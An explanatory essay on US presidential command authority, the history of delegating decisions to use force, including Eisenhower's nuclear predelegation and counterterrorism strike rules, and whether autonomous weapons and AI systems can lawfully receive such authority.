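# Presidential Command Authority and the Delegation of Lethal Decisions to AI Systems

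## Who may order the use of military force in the United States

Presidential command authority is the President's constitutional power to order the armed forces to act. An order to use force passes down the chain of command, a line of officials and officers, until it reaches someone who can fire a weapon.

For most of American history, people made every decision in the chain of command, and other people advised them. Officers now also use software that finds and ranks possible targets for their approval. Some weapons can select and attack a target once a crew has switched them on, and military planners have begun to write about systems that would start an action while people only watch. How much of the decision to use force a government may hand to such systems depends first on who has the authority to make it now. In the United States, that authority is set out in the Constitution, a 1986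 statute, and the orders that commanders write for each operation.

### What the Constitution settles

The Commander in Chief Clause in Article II of the Constitution makes the President "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy" and of the state militias when they are in federal service. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that the Constitution does not define what the President may do as commander in chief or specify how far Congress may influence the way he commands.

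The law professors Ramsey and Vladeck write in *Commander in Chief Clause* that the Clause has two uncontested purposes, to put the military under civilian control and to give that control to one person. Congress therefore cannot give supreme command to anybody else, and presumably cannot put part of the forces outside the President's control. It tried something close to this in 1867, during its quarrel with President Andrew Johnson, when it attached a rider to a spending bill that required all military orders to pass through General Ulysses S. Grant and voided any that did not. Ramsey and Vladeck think the rider probably violated the Clause.

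Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and pay for the army and navy, and make rules for their "Government and Regulation". A draft at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 let Congress "make" war. James Madison proposed "declare" instead, mainly so that the President could still repel a sudden attack. Rufus King of Massachusetts added that readers might take "make" to mean "conduct", which he considered the executive's job, and the delegates adopted the change. The Constitution thus divides these powers fairly clearly between Congress, which decides whether the country goes to war and writes the standing rules for its forces, and the President, who runs the fighting.

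The Constitution does not specify how large an operation the President may begin without congressional approval, or when a congressional rule for the forces becomes an order about how to fight. Congress tried to settle some of these questions in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which several presidents have called unconstitutional.

In recent decades presidents have often begun military operations without waiting for Congress. They have some support from the Supreme Court, which in the Prize Cases (1863) upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of southern ports and reasoned that a president whose country is under attack must act without waiting for legislation. But modern presidents have gone well beyond defense against attack. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, Barack Obama joined the air campaign over Libya in 2011 with no authorizing law. Two years later he asked Congress to approve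 strikes on Syria, although he believed he did not need its approval, and Congress did not give it. Donald Trump ordered strikes on three Syrian chemical weapons facilities in 2018. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the strikes needed no vote in Congress, because the President had reasonably found them to be in the national interest and because the expected fighting would not amount to war "in the constitutional sense". Both parts of that test require judgment, and the second also requires someone to predict how the other side will respond.

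### The line below the President

Congress laid down the chain of command in its present form in 1986, in the law known as the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Under the United States Code's section on *Combatant commands*, the chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters that controls forces from several services at once, often for one region of the world. Central Command, or CENTCOM, covers the Middle East. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and its head the Secretary of War. The statute keeps the older names, and "the Pentagon" serves for both.)

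This chain of command applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president may leave out a link.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is not in the chain of command. Under the next section of the United States Code, *Role of Chairman of Joint Chiefs of Staff*, the President may send orders through the Chairman and assign him duties that help the President and the Secretary to command. The Secretary may also make him responsible for overseeing the combatant commands, but this gives him no command authority. He can advise on orders and pass them on, but he cannot issue his own to a combatant commander.

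The statute names no offices in the chain of command below the combatant commander, who is an admiral or a general. Unless the President or the Secretary overrules him, the commander may set the rest of the chain within his command, employ his forces "as he considers necessary to carry out missions assigned to the command", and assign command functions to subordinate commanders. He can therefore choose which of his subordinates will make decisions. He remains responsible to the President and the Secretary for how the command performs its missions, and he must promptly tell the Secretary if he thinks his authority is too weak to command effectively.

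### One order, from the President to the crew

The opening of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American air campaign against Iran, shows how the chain of command works in practice. Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Chairman, General Dan Caine, described the opening to reporters two days later. Most of the account below comes from Iran Watch's copy of that briefing, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

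Before the President gave the final order, planners had spent months, and on some parts years, refining plans against what Caine called "this particular target set". The Pentagon had also spent about thirty days moving ships, aircraft and troops into the region, on the Secretary's order, to give the President credible options. Caine read out the President's final order: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." CENTCOM received it through the Secretary at 3:38 p.m. on Friday 27 February.

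That message names no target, weapon or unit. Those details are in other documents. In an operation order, a commander tells subordinate commanders what each of them is to do, with what forces and when. The accompanying rules of engagement are standing orders on when and against whom forces may fire, and whose approval they need first. At CENTCOM, the commander was Admiral Brad Cooper. Under him, one general ran the defense against missiles and drones, a vice admiral led the fight against the Iranian navy, and another general directed the air attack.

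Hegseth told reporters that the forces had "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". He did not describe the rules that applied. If he meant "maximum authorities" in the usual military sense, fewer attacks needed approval from higher up, and junior people made more of the decisions.

The first strikes came at 1:15 a.m. Washington time, more than nine hours after the President's message. Over 100 aircraft took part in the first wave. Navy ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles, and ground units fired long-range weapons. Within 24 hours the force had struck more than 1,000 targets.

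The people who fired made different kinds of choices. A Tomahawk crew fires at a place it cannot see, which planners have picked, often days earlier. A strike aircraft's pilot usually has an assigned target too, but may arrive to find that it has moved or that civilians are next to it. The Patriot crews on the defensive side had no assigned targets. Their targets were the missiles Iran launched, and they had minutes at best to respond.

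### Three levels of decision

Several decisions came between the President's approval and each explosion, and they differ enough that an argument about AI in one may not apply to another.

The President made the resort-to-force decision, which is the decision to begin or widen military action against a state or group. Such decisions are rare and mostly political, and they often follow weeks of deliberation. The Constitution has more to do with this kind of decision than with other decisions about military force.

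Someone must then approve the campaign's objectives, plan and target list. Neither Hegseth nor Caine said who had approved the target list for Epic Fury. In American practice, the commander of the operation usually approves it, though the Secretary or the President may reserve certain sensitive targets for their own decision. The later part of the Department of War's briefing transcript indicates roughly how the work was divided once the campaign had started. The President set the objectives and the tempo. CENTCOM ran the targeting cycle of choosing targets, striking them and assessing the damage, and Cooper adjusted "his plan and fires" as the assessments came in. Cooper had to ask for any additional forces, and the Secretary and the President would consider the options.

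The engagement decision comes last. It is the decision to fire on a particular target within an operation already ordered. Presidents make very few of these. At a thousand targets a day, a president would have to review one about every 86 seconds around the clock, which no president could do. Many targets also become targets only after the president gives the order. Hegseth said that American aircraft over southern Iran would "destroy anything that moves that would attempt to shoot us", and nobody can put a missile launcher on a target list until it leaves its shelter.

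Presidents customarily delegate command of the forces in the field, but the Constitution does not require them to, according to *The President as Commander of the Armed Forces*, a legal annotation published by Justia. Lincoln ordered a general advance in early 1862 to get a slow commander moving. Harry Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In January 2020, Trump ordered the strike in Iraq that killed Qasem Soleimani, who led the Quds Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Trump decided to use force and chose the target in the same order, although someone else still had to release the weapon.

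The levels can also overlap when a lower-level decision has wider consequences. Suppose the captain of a destroyer fires on an approaching aircraft from a country at peace with the United States. Her engagement decision was probably lawful if she reasonably believed that her ship was under attack, but it may also have started a war. An officer or machine that can fire first at another state's forces therefore has some power over whether the United States goes to war.

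### Where software comes in

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve, and does not fire weapons itself. It can serve any of the three levels, from a crew deciding which of forty radar tracks is the most dangerous to a president trying to predict what Iran will do next.

The Pentagon defines semi-autonomous and autonomous weapon systems in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship is semi-autonomous if an operator picked the ship. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot batteries come close to this in automatic mode. Once the crew switches it on, the battery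 fires at incoming objects that fit its criteria unless someone stops it.

Neither definition depends on AI. Engineers built automatic air defenses decades ago with ordinary programmed rules. Even a very advanced targeting program is not a weapon system if one person must approve each target and another must fire. People often call all of these "autonomous weapons", and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

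A system with a human "in the loop" does not fire until a person acts, while a system with a human "on the loop" fires by itself as a person watches and can step in. If that person is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does nothing, the weapon fires only under the second arrangement.

The Pentagon has started to plan for giving AI systems more autonomy. Bloomberg reporters reviewed a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not release, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop "in which a human initiates actions". Its drafters envision future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and they add that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". These plans appear in a chapter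 about the future, which authorizes no particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions count as critical.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify which human. A sergeant at a Patriot console and the President in the White House both count, but they have very different legal powers and information. A rule that some human must approve a strike could leave every decision to the sergeant. Requiring the President's approval would be unworkable for a thousand targets a day, though perhaps not for the order that begins a war. The open question is which of these decisions a person must make, and who that person must be.

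## How presidents have delegated decisions to use force to other people

Presidents leave most decisions about force to subordinates, and some have even let generals decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Delegation means giving someone else the power to make a decision that would otherwise be one's own, while remaining answerable for it. It differs from an order that leaves the recipient nothing to decide. The Tomahawk crews in Epic Fury, for instance, carried out a decision that planners had already made. Delegation also differs from seeking advice, as presidents do from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

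Most orders leave some decisions to the subordinate. If the President orders an admiral to defeat an enemy's navy, the admiral has to obey, but he decides which ships to attack and when. A rough test for delegation is whether the subordinate could lawfully have decided otherwise and could act without asking for further approval.

In predelegation, the President grants a subordinate authority in advance, to take effect only if conditions stated by the President arise. The subordinate later judges whether they have arisen, and in a crisis that judgment may matter more than the President's choice of conditions.

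### The legal basis

Section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code sets a general rule for delegating powers that Congress has given the President by statute. The President may authorize the head of a department or agency, or any executive official whose appointment requires the Senate's consent, to perform a function without his further approval. He must put the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He may attach any conditions he thinks advisable and revoke the delegation at any time, and he remains responsible for what the official does.

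Many delegations of this kind are routine. In 1951 Harry Truman delegated a long list of functions to the Secretary of the Interior, including approving rules on the sale of helium. The order as it now stands also lets the Secretary delegate those functions to his deputy. A president could plausibly delegate a function under section 301 to a four-star commander, whose appointment needs the Senate's consent, but could not delegate one to a sergeant.

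Under the next section of the U.S. Code, *Scope of delegation of functions*, the general rule does not apply where another statute forbids delegation or specifies who may receive the function. The section also preserves any "existing or inherent right" of the President to delegate, so a president can argue that he may delegate some powers without following section 301.

That argument is strongest for powers that come directly from the Constitution, such as command of the armed forces. No clause lists the parts of command that a president must keep. One could infer a limit from the Commander in Chief Clause, because giving a general permanent, unconditional power to start wars would defeat the clause's purpose of civilian control. But courts have had little occasion to test that inference.

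The President may himself be using power that Congress delegated to him. *Delegating War Powers*, by the law professors Ramsey and Waxman, points out that the United States fought every major war of the last sixty years under a law that let the President decide whether to start it. The 2002 resolution on Iraq, for example, authorized the President to use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate". Such laws were rare and narrow in the early republic and became accepted practice only during the Cold War.

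The Supreme Court generally lets Congress delegate a power if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" for using it. This test is easy to meet, and several justices want to make it stricter. Ramsey and Waxman find little historical support for the view that the power to start a war is unusually easy to delegate, or for the view that Congress can never delegate it.

### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

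Dwight Eisenhower made the gravest delegation that historians have documented. The National Security Archive, a Washington research center that presses the government to declassify its papers, gives the chronology in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In 1956 Eisenhower let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic and European Commands and of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range nuclear bombers and missiles.

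He wanted the country to be able to retaliate even if a Soviet attack on Washington had killed him. Warning times were also shrinking. In a declassified account published by the National Security Archive, an official recalled that a president once had three or four hours to decide, and that missiles had cut this to 15 minutes. The official thought even 15 minutes was unrealistic because a submarine could attack with no warning.

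How much a commander could do alone depended on what the enemy had done. A summary that the White House aide McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1964, which the National Security Archive later obtained, sets out the scheme:

- Against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the President. Eisenhower considered this "a very much less serious matter", because the targets were some distance from civilians.
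- If Soviet forces attacked the continental United States or American forces abroad, a commander had to make "every effort" to reach the President first, so far as he could do so and still preserve his command.
- If he could not reach the President and Soviet strategic forces had attacked the United States, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory.
- If the attack fell only on American forces overseas, their commander could use nuclear weapons against the "hostile forces" but could not strike the Soviet Union itself.

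The instructions had other safeguards. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains that they described the attacks that would trigger the authority, so that a minor clash would not. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the President or his successor. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the version written for Strategic Air Command, refers to a nuclear attack that "has in fact occurred", confirmed through procedures the President had approved. Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself and tightened the wording. He also did not want the commanders to pass the authority down without his specific approval, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe.

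Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

The instructions were careful, but they left gaps. Burr notes that, apart from a reference to missiles, they did not distinguish nuclear attacks on forces overseas from conventional ones. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. The ban on passing the authority down may also have failed. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, claimed in 1977 that officers as junior as majors had received it, according to NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. He later wrote that Pacific Command lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. If so, losing contact with Washington, a condition that seemed to require a catastrophe,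 was routine in the Pacific.

Eisenhower's successors disliked his instructions predelegating the use of nuclear weapons, but they kept them. In January 1961 Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Cuban Missile Crisis. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. A year later McNamara recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions, and Johnson approved a version that was "basically the same".

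During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed. Bundy suggested a statement in case Eisenhower accused the White House of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

Four years later, Johnson changed the instructions. Notes of an October 1968 meeting, published by the National Security Archive, record that the old orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. The revised orders allowed a response against only one of them. According to the Archive, Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, had called the existing situation "dangerous".

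Most of what happened after that is still secret. The Brookings analyst Bruce Blair found signs that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. The Clinton White House would not discuss predelegation in 1998, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites other sources who said parts of it survived. No commander ever used the authority, so nobody knows whether the safeguards would have worked.

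### Self-defense by the commander on the spot

Commanders also have standing authority to fire in self-defense without asking the President, even when the President can be reached. Under the Pentagon's Standing Rules of Engagement, a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

This may not count as delegation, because if the right is inherent, as the rules describe it, the President does not grant it. But the President decides where to send the unit, and he and his subordinates decide how broadly the rules define a threat. The officer then decides whether to fire on a foreign force, much as if the President had delegated that decision.

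Since 2001, American forces have used self-defense to justify much more than returning fire. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (Gaston, 2019) begins with a strike on 5 March 2016, when American drones and jets hit a training camp in Somalia and killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters of the Islamist group al-Shabab. The Pentagon justified the strike as "tactical defense" of American units and the African Union troops working with them. The obvious legal basis would have been the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, in which Congress approved war on those responsible for the September 11 attacks, but the Pentagon said it did not consider these fighters to be among the affiliated forces that the law covered.

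In June 2017 American forces in Syria shot down an armed Iranian drone and a Syrian government jet. The United States again justified this as defense of partner forces. Congress had not authorized a war against Syria or Iran.

Troops may enter a country under an authorization to fight one enemy, then fight another because they judge that it threatens them or their partners. The constitutional problem, Gaston argues, is that broad presidential theories of war power make these strikes easy to justify, and each strike then becomes a precedent for a still broader theory. Gaston wants restrictions. The article relies partly on interviews with people who had applied the rules, including some interviews from Gaston's earlier studies. Nearly all the interviewees are anonymous, so particular accounts are hard to check. The strikes themselves are public, though, and striking a training camp goes far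 beyond a sentry returning fire.

Rules of engagement can put the United States in a fight with another state before the President has decided anything. Some lawyers therefore seem too quick to dismiss the delegation of force as a matter for those rules, and so of policy rather than law.

### Who approves a counterterrorism strike

A planned strike on a terrorism suspect is different because there is often time to ask for approval. Each recent president has changed who must give it.

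Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013 kept decisions to use force against suspects outside conventional war zones under close White House oversight. Senior officials from several agencies reviewed proposals, and the President made the decision when they disagreed or when the target was an American. The suspect had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Forces also needed near certainty that the suspect was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians.

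Donald Trump gave commanders more authority over strikes outside conventional war zones. In 2017 he first exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from the existing guidance on these strikes and then replaced it. Under his rules, the White House approved a plan for each country, and commanders chose targets within the plan. Joe Biden took back approval of these strikes when he entered office in January 2021. His October 2022 memorandum generally required the President's approval before a suspect could be targeted.

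Self-defense remained an exception even when Biden's controls were tightest. In July 2021, Africa Command struck al-Shabab without White House approval, on the grounds that its commander already had the authority to defend partner forces, whose American advisers were working remotely.

CBS News reported in February 2025 that Secretary Hegseth had loosened the Biden limits and given commanders more freedom to order airstrikes and raids. Presidents have moved this authority up and down the chain of command several times in about twelve years, without new legislation. The public has usually learned the rules late. The government released Obama's guidance in 2016, after a lawsuit, and Trump's first set of rules in 2021, after he had left office.

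### Costs and benefits

In her 2024 article *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that such delegation can blur political accountability for decisions with very high stakes. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she adds that it can obscure who made a particular decision.

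When the United States began striking suspected drug boats on 2 September 2025, Trump announced the first strike as his own order. Reporters later revealed that a second strike had killed survivors of the first. The White House then said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the second strike under authority from Hegseth, and Hegseth said he had not stayed to watch it. Voters who objected could blame Trump, Hegseth or Bradley, and each of them could say that another was responsible.

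Deeks's next concern is that a subordinate may not do what the President would have wanted, even when trying to follow instructions, as when McNamara's imagined commander mistakes an accident for an attack. Deeks also observes that lower officials are generally less alert to the full range of foreign policy concerns at a given moment. An officer protecting a partner force in Syria who sees a jet approaching may not know what American diplomats are discussing with Moscow that week. Finally, delegating to anyone below the Secretary of Defense moves control from civilians to military officers.

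There is also a good case for delegation. Some decisions have to be fast, and the person on the spot may know things that Washington does not, such as whether civilians have just walked into the target area. Delegation also helps command to survive. *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a report that considered an attack that killed or disabled the President and all seventeen successors. The report could not identify who could then order a response. Written instructions may even restrain a commander who would otherwise have to improvise. Eisenhower's instructions, for example, barred an automatic attack on Soviet territory when only forces overseas were under attack.

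*Delegating National Security* (Knowles, 2021) argues that some delegation is also unavoidable, because the security agencies are so entrenched that even the President must leave them vast discretion.

The benefits of delegation depend on the decision. Speed is a strong reason to let a ship's captain shoot down a missile, but a weak reason to delegate a strike on a man whom analysts have watched for weeks. Delegation can also keep command working if leaders are killed or cut off, which matters a great deal in a nuclear war but hardly at all in a raid in Somalia. A president therefore can't justify delegating the raid by pointing to the need for speed in missile defense.

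### Features of an acceptable delegation

Section 301 does not govern every military delegation, and Eisenhower did not publish his delegation in the Federal Register. Its requirements are still a sensible standard for delegations it does not govern, because the precedents looked worst where a requirement was missing.

**A named recipient.** Eisenhower's instructions went to a handful of commanders whom he knew, and he told the Pentagon to meet them and make sure they understood the "letter and spirit". If Ellsberg was right that majors ended up with the same authority, the President no longer knew who could start a nuclear war. Unit self-defense has no short list of recipients, which is tolerable for returning fire and much less so for destroying a training camp. (Whether a machine could be a recipient at all is a separate question.)

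When a president delegates the use of force under stated conditions, each condition needs to be narrow, and the recipient has to be able to tell whether it holds. "A nuclear attack has occurred" is narrow, though McNamara doubted that a commander could be sure of it. "The President cannot be reached" is easy to check but may be true when there is no emergency. "Hostile intent" requires the officer to guess what someone else is about to do. Much of the growth in self-defense strikes came from officers interpreting hostile intent broadly, or from extending the protection to partners.

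The President must be able to revoke delegated authority in time to prevent its use. Biden withdrew strike approval from commanders on taking office. Eisenhower's instructions expired when communications returned, but by then a commander might already have launched. Revoking authority does little good after the first use if the decision can't be undone, so the President has to rely more on the conditions set beforehand.

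Someone outside a delegation arrangement should know that it exists. Nuclear predelegation badly failed this requirement because Johnson denied it to voters and the public saw almost no documents about it until 1998. Secrecy about war plans is often justified, but a classified report to a few members of Congress would have revealed nothing to the Soviet Union. Deeks says that presidents have more recently let the military launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval, and she asks whether Congress may limit such delegations or at least require reports of them.

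Her article also identifies gaps in what Congress and even the President know about current delegations. A new president inherits his predecessors' instructions and cannot revoke one he doesn't know about.

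## Whether a machine can receive delegated authority to use force

The delegations described so far all went to people. A president who expects an attack to leave no time for human decisions might want a machine to respond. If switching on such a machine counts as delegation, the limits on delegation apply to it, including any rule about who may receive the authority. If the machine only carries out an order the President gave earlier, those limits do not apply, because the President made the decision himself.

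American law has not settled whether a machine can receive delegated authority to use force. Ashley Deeks raised the question at the end of her article on presidential delegations and returned to it in a 2024 paper, *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*. In the paper's abstract, she writes that using autonomy to initiate force "may effectively constitute a delegation" to a machine. There is also a respectable argument that it does not.

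### The argument that nothing is delegated

The President can order force in advance, to be used only if a stated condition is met. Governments have relied on such orders for centuries. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, note that naval commanders used to sail with written orders for situations they might meet once out of contact. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions worked similarly. Feaver and Geers write that such instructions "take the place of the orders" the President would have given if he could, so a commander who followed them would have acted lawfully.

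The next premise is that a machine that detects the condition only carries out the order. It cannot decide otherwise, as a human delegate lawfully could, so if it fails to fire when the condition holds, it has malfunctioned. On this view, the President decided to use force when he gave the order, and only the date was unknown.

The premise about advance orders is hard to object to, so long as the President could lawfully have given the same order when the force is used. An advance order to invade another country, for example, needs as much approval from Congress as an immediate one. An order given in advance is still the President's order, though it is riskier because he knows less about the circumstances.

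The premise about the machine is weaker, because whether it holds depends on the condition. "Fire when a ship touches the casing" leaves nothing to interpret, but "fire if an attack is imminent" and "fire if the aircraft shows hostile intent" leave the important judgment to whoever applies them. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them "before they take off the ground". Another general might have looked at the same airfields and waited, and an order that allows both responses leaves whoever carries it out to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

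The Supreme Court considered a similar question in Field v. Clark (1892), a tariff case. Congress had told the President to suspend duty-free entry of sugar, coffee and some other goods from any country whose own duties he considered "unequal and unreasonable". The majority held that Congress had delegated no legislative power, because the President was a "mere agent" who announced that the condition had arisen. Two justices disagreed because they thought the law gave him real discretion. The majority's reasoning would help a president argue that a machine was the mere agent of his order. But lawyers now usually describe such laws as delegations and ask whether Congress gave enough guidance, under the "intelligible principle" test that *Delegating War Powers* discusses.

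A defender of the argument can reply that a machine never interprets "hostile intent", because people have made that judgment in advance. Engineers replace the phrase with things that sensors can measure, such as speed, heading and radar emissions, and set the values at which the weapon fires. But the condition in the software then differs from the condition in the President's order, and the person who chose the values may have been a contractor balancing false alarms against missed attacks. In that case, the contractor has made part of the President's decision, although nobody meant to delegate it.

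Software that learns from examples is even harder to fit into the argument. Its developers choose the examples and test the results, but they do not write out the cases in which it will fire. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, cites Tim McFarland's observation that people are more likely to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact steps it will take. If nobody foresaw a case, it is hard to argue that somebody decided it in advance. The law of delegation probably does not need to answer the philosophical question of whether a machine can "really" judge. How much people decided before they switched the machine on matters more.

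### Five systems, from a naval mine to a choice of enemy

The people who lay a naval mine choose where it goes, when it becomes active and what sets it off. In May 1972 Richard Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's ports, and that foreign ships had three daylight periods to leave before the mines became active. After that, a mine needed only to detect a ship to explode. The conditional-order argument fits this case very well, but it also implies that a president who orders a minefield has accepted the sinking of any ship that enters it, because a simple mine responds to a hospital ship as it does to a destroyer.

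A warship's automatic missile defense leaves more to the machine. The Phalanx gun on many American ships can search for incoming objects, track them and fire by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. Engineers define in advance which movements count as a threat, and the captain decides when and where to switch the gun on. The gun then has to identify the objects that fit the criteria. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and some rounds hit the Missouri.

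Such errors don't defeat the argument, since people fire at decoys too. Whether an object is a missile about to hit the ship is a physical question, and in a war zone a captain can answer it fairly well in advance with a few numbers. She can't do that for a neutral patrol plane in peacetime, when the question is what the pilot intends. If she leaves the gun in automatic mode in that situation, it may fire in a case she never decided.

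With cyber defenses, it matters whether the system acts outside its owner's network. Deeks describes Tutelage, a Pentagon tool that inspects three million data packets a second on an unclassified network to prevent attacks. No person could work that fast, but the tool does nothing to anyone else's computers. Blocking an intruder falls easily within the executive's power to repel attacks.

A system that strikes back by itself is harder to justify. The National Security Agency reportedly developed or tried to develop one that would detect malicious traffic, stop it and counterattack. People could specify in advance which patterns of traffic count as an attack and which enemy computers to damage in reply. The system would still have to determine who was attacking, how serious the attack was and what response would be proportionate. Attackers often route their operations through other people's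 machines, so the counterattack could hit a company in a neutral country. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was willing to accept automated counterattacks but recognized that one might inadvertently crash an airplane.

Governments have also said they will judge whether a cyber operation is an armed attack partly by the attacker's apparent intent. In 2020 Deeks considered it "virtually impossible" for an autonomous system to assess intent before responding. Software has become much better at weighing evidence since then, but evidence of intent often lies outside the network, in a diplomatic message or an agent's report. Two automatic systems might also trigger each other's responses before anyone could intervene, as trading algorithms have done in causing sudden stock market crashes. Deeks adds that a third country could deliberately set off such an exchange.

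Section 1642 of the US defense authorization act for 2019 lets the military disrupt cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, but it leaves the main judgment to people. The President and the Secretary of Defense must first determine that the country is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" against the United States. Software cannot make that determination, because Congress assigned it to the holders of those two offices. Once they have made it, a system that responds only to the named country's known attack signatures comes fairly close to carrying out their decision. But another state could imitate those signatures to draw the United States into a fight with the named country.

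The same reasoning extends uncomfortably to nuclear retaliation. In War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider an autonomous nuclear command system, which in their view would guarantee retaliation after a sneak attack. People could choose the weapons and targets in advance, along with a narrow condition for launch, such as several nuclear explosions on American soil followed by silence from every official able to give an order. The machine would only have to confirm that the condition held. If a president had studied the plan, switched the system on himself during a crisis and could switch it off again, he would have a good claim to have made the decision to retaliate. It might still be a terrible decision, because a false reading could kill millions and he would have given up the chance to check it.

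An episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis shows why that chance matters. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, recounts how American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. The submarine had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, the crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them, and the officers already had permission to use nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. A machine programmed to fire if there were explosions near the hull and no contact with command would have fired. Arkhipov could prevent the launch because he was free to decide otherwise, though LeMay had the same freedom and planned to use it to strike first.

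The conditional-order argument fails for a system that selects whom to attack in a new conflict. Suppose a president activates a fleet of armed drones with the instruction to defend American forces in the western Pacific, and leaves the software to determine whether an attack is coming, from which country, and what to hit in reply. The president has set an aim and a region, but the software's output determines whether there is a war and with whom. Israel's Harpy drone, Leys's example of an autonomous weapon, makes a much narrower selection. It searches for radar emissions and dives onto their source, but only after the people who launched it have chosen the enemy.

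An ordinary rule of self-defense could in effect let a machine choose its country's enemies, though no government is known to have built a machine for that purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) retells a hypothetical in which Estonian and Russian soldiers patrol their border, each side accompanied by a robot with a machine gun. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot records the shots. If the robot is instructed to return fire, Russian forces will be shooting at a NATO member although nobody in Moscow has chosen to fight one.

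### Deeks's proposals to Congress

Deeks expects that governments may see such systems as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other attacks too fast for people to answer. In the 2024 paper, she asks any government that wants systems with significant autonomy in starting hostilities to first examine how its law treats delegating that decision. Her two examples of systems that would raise this problem are a nuclear command system that decides on its own when to launch and a cyber system that sets off hidden implants to damage an attacker's equipment. She also urges Congress to write laws that ensure strong oversight. If these systems involve delegation, they may have the drawbacks she finds in delegation to officers, such as weaker civilian control and confusion about who made a decision.

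Her 2020 article makes more detailed proposals, partly to address the problem of timing. Once the military deploys a cyber tool that can act outside its own network at machine speed, nobody can consult Congress about a particular operation. The Pentagon must report sensitive cyber operations to the congressional defense committees within forty-eight hours, but a confrontation between two automatic systems could escalate badly before then. Congress therefore has to set limits before anyone uses the tool.

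Deeks would have legislators decide first whether to accept highly autonomous cyber tools at all. If they do, she proposes that they:

- define the situations in which the military may use the tools, and against which adversaries
- specify what effects they will tolerate, perhaps only effects that the military can reverse
- require "hard stops on escalation"
- consider allowing only software whose outputs people can explain or interpret.

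Deeks also cites McFarland's suggestion that a cyber weapon might find targets by itself but need a person's confirmation before attacking them. Congress could extend the forty-eight-hour reports to sensitive operations against any country, and send them to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees as well. For legislators who doubt they can follow the technology, Deeks suggests a commission of independent experts with security clearances.

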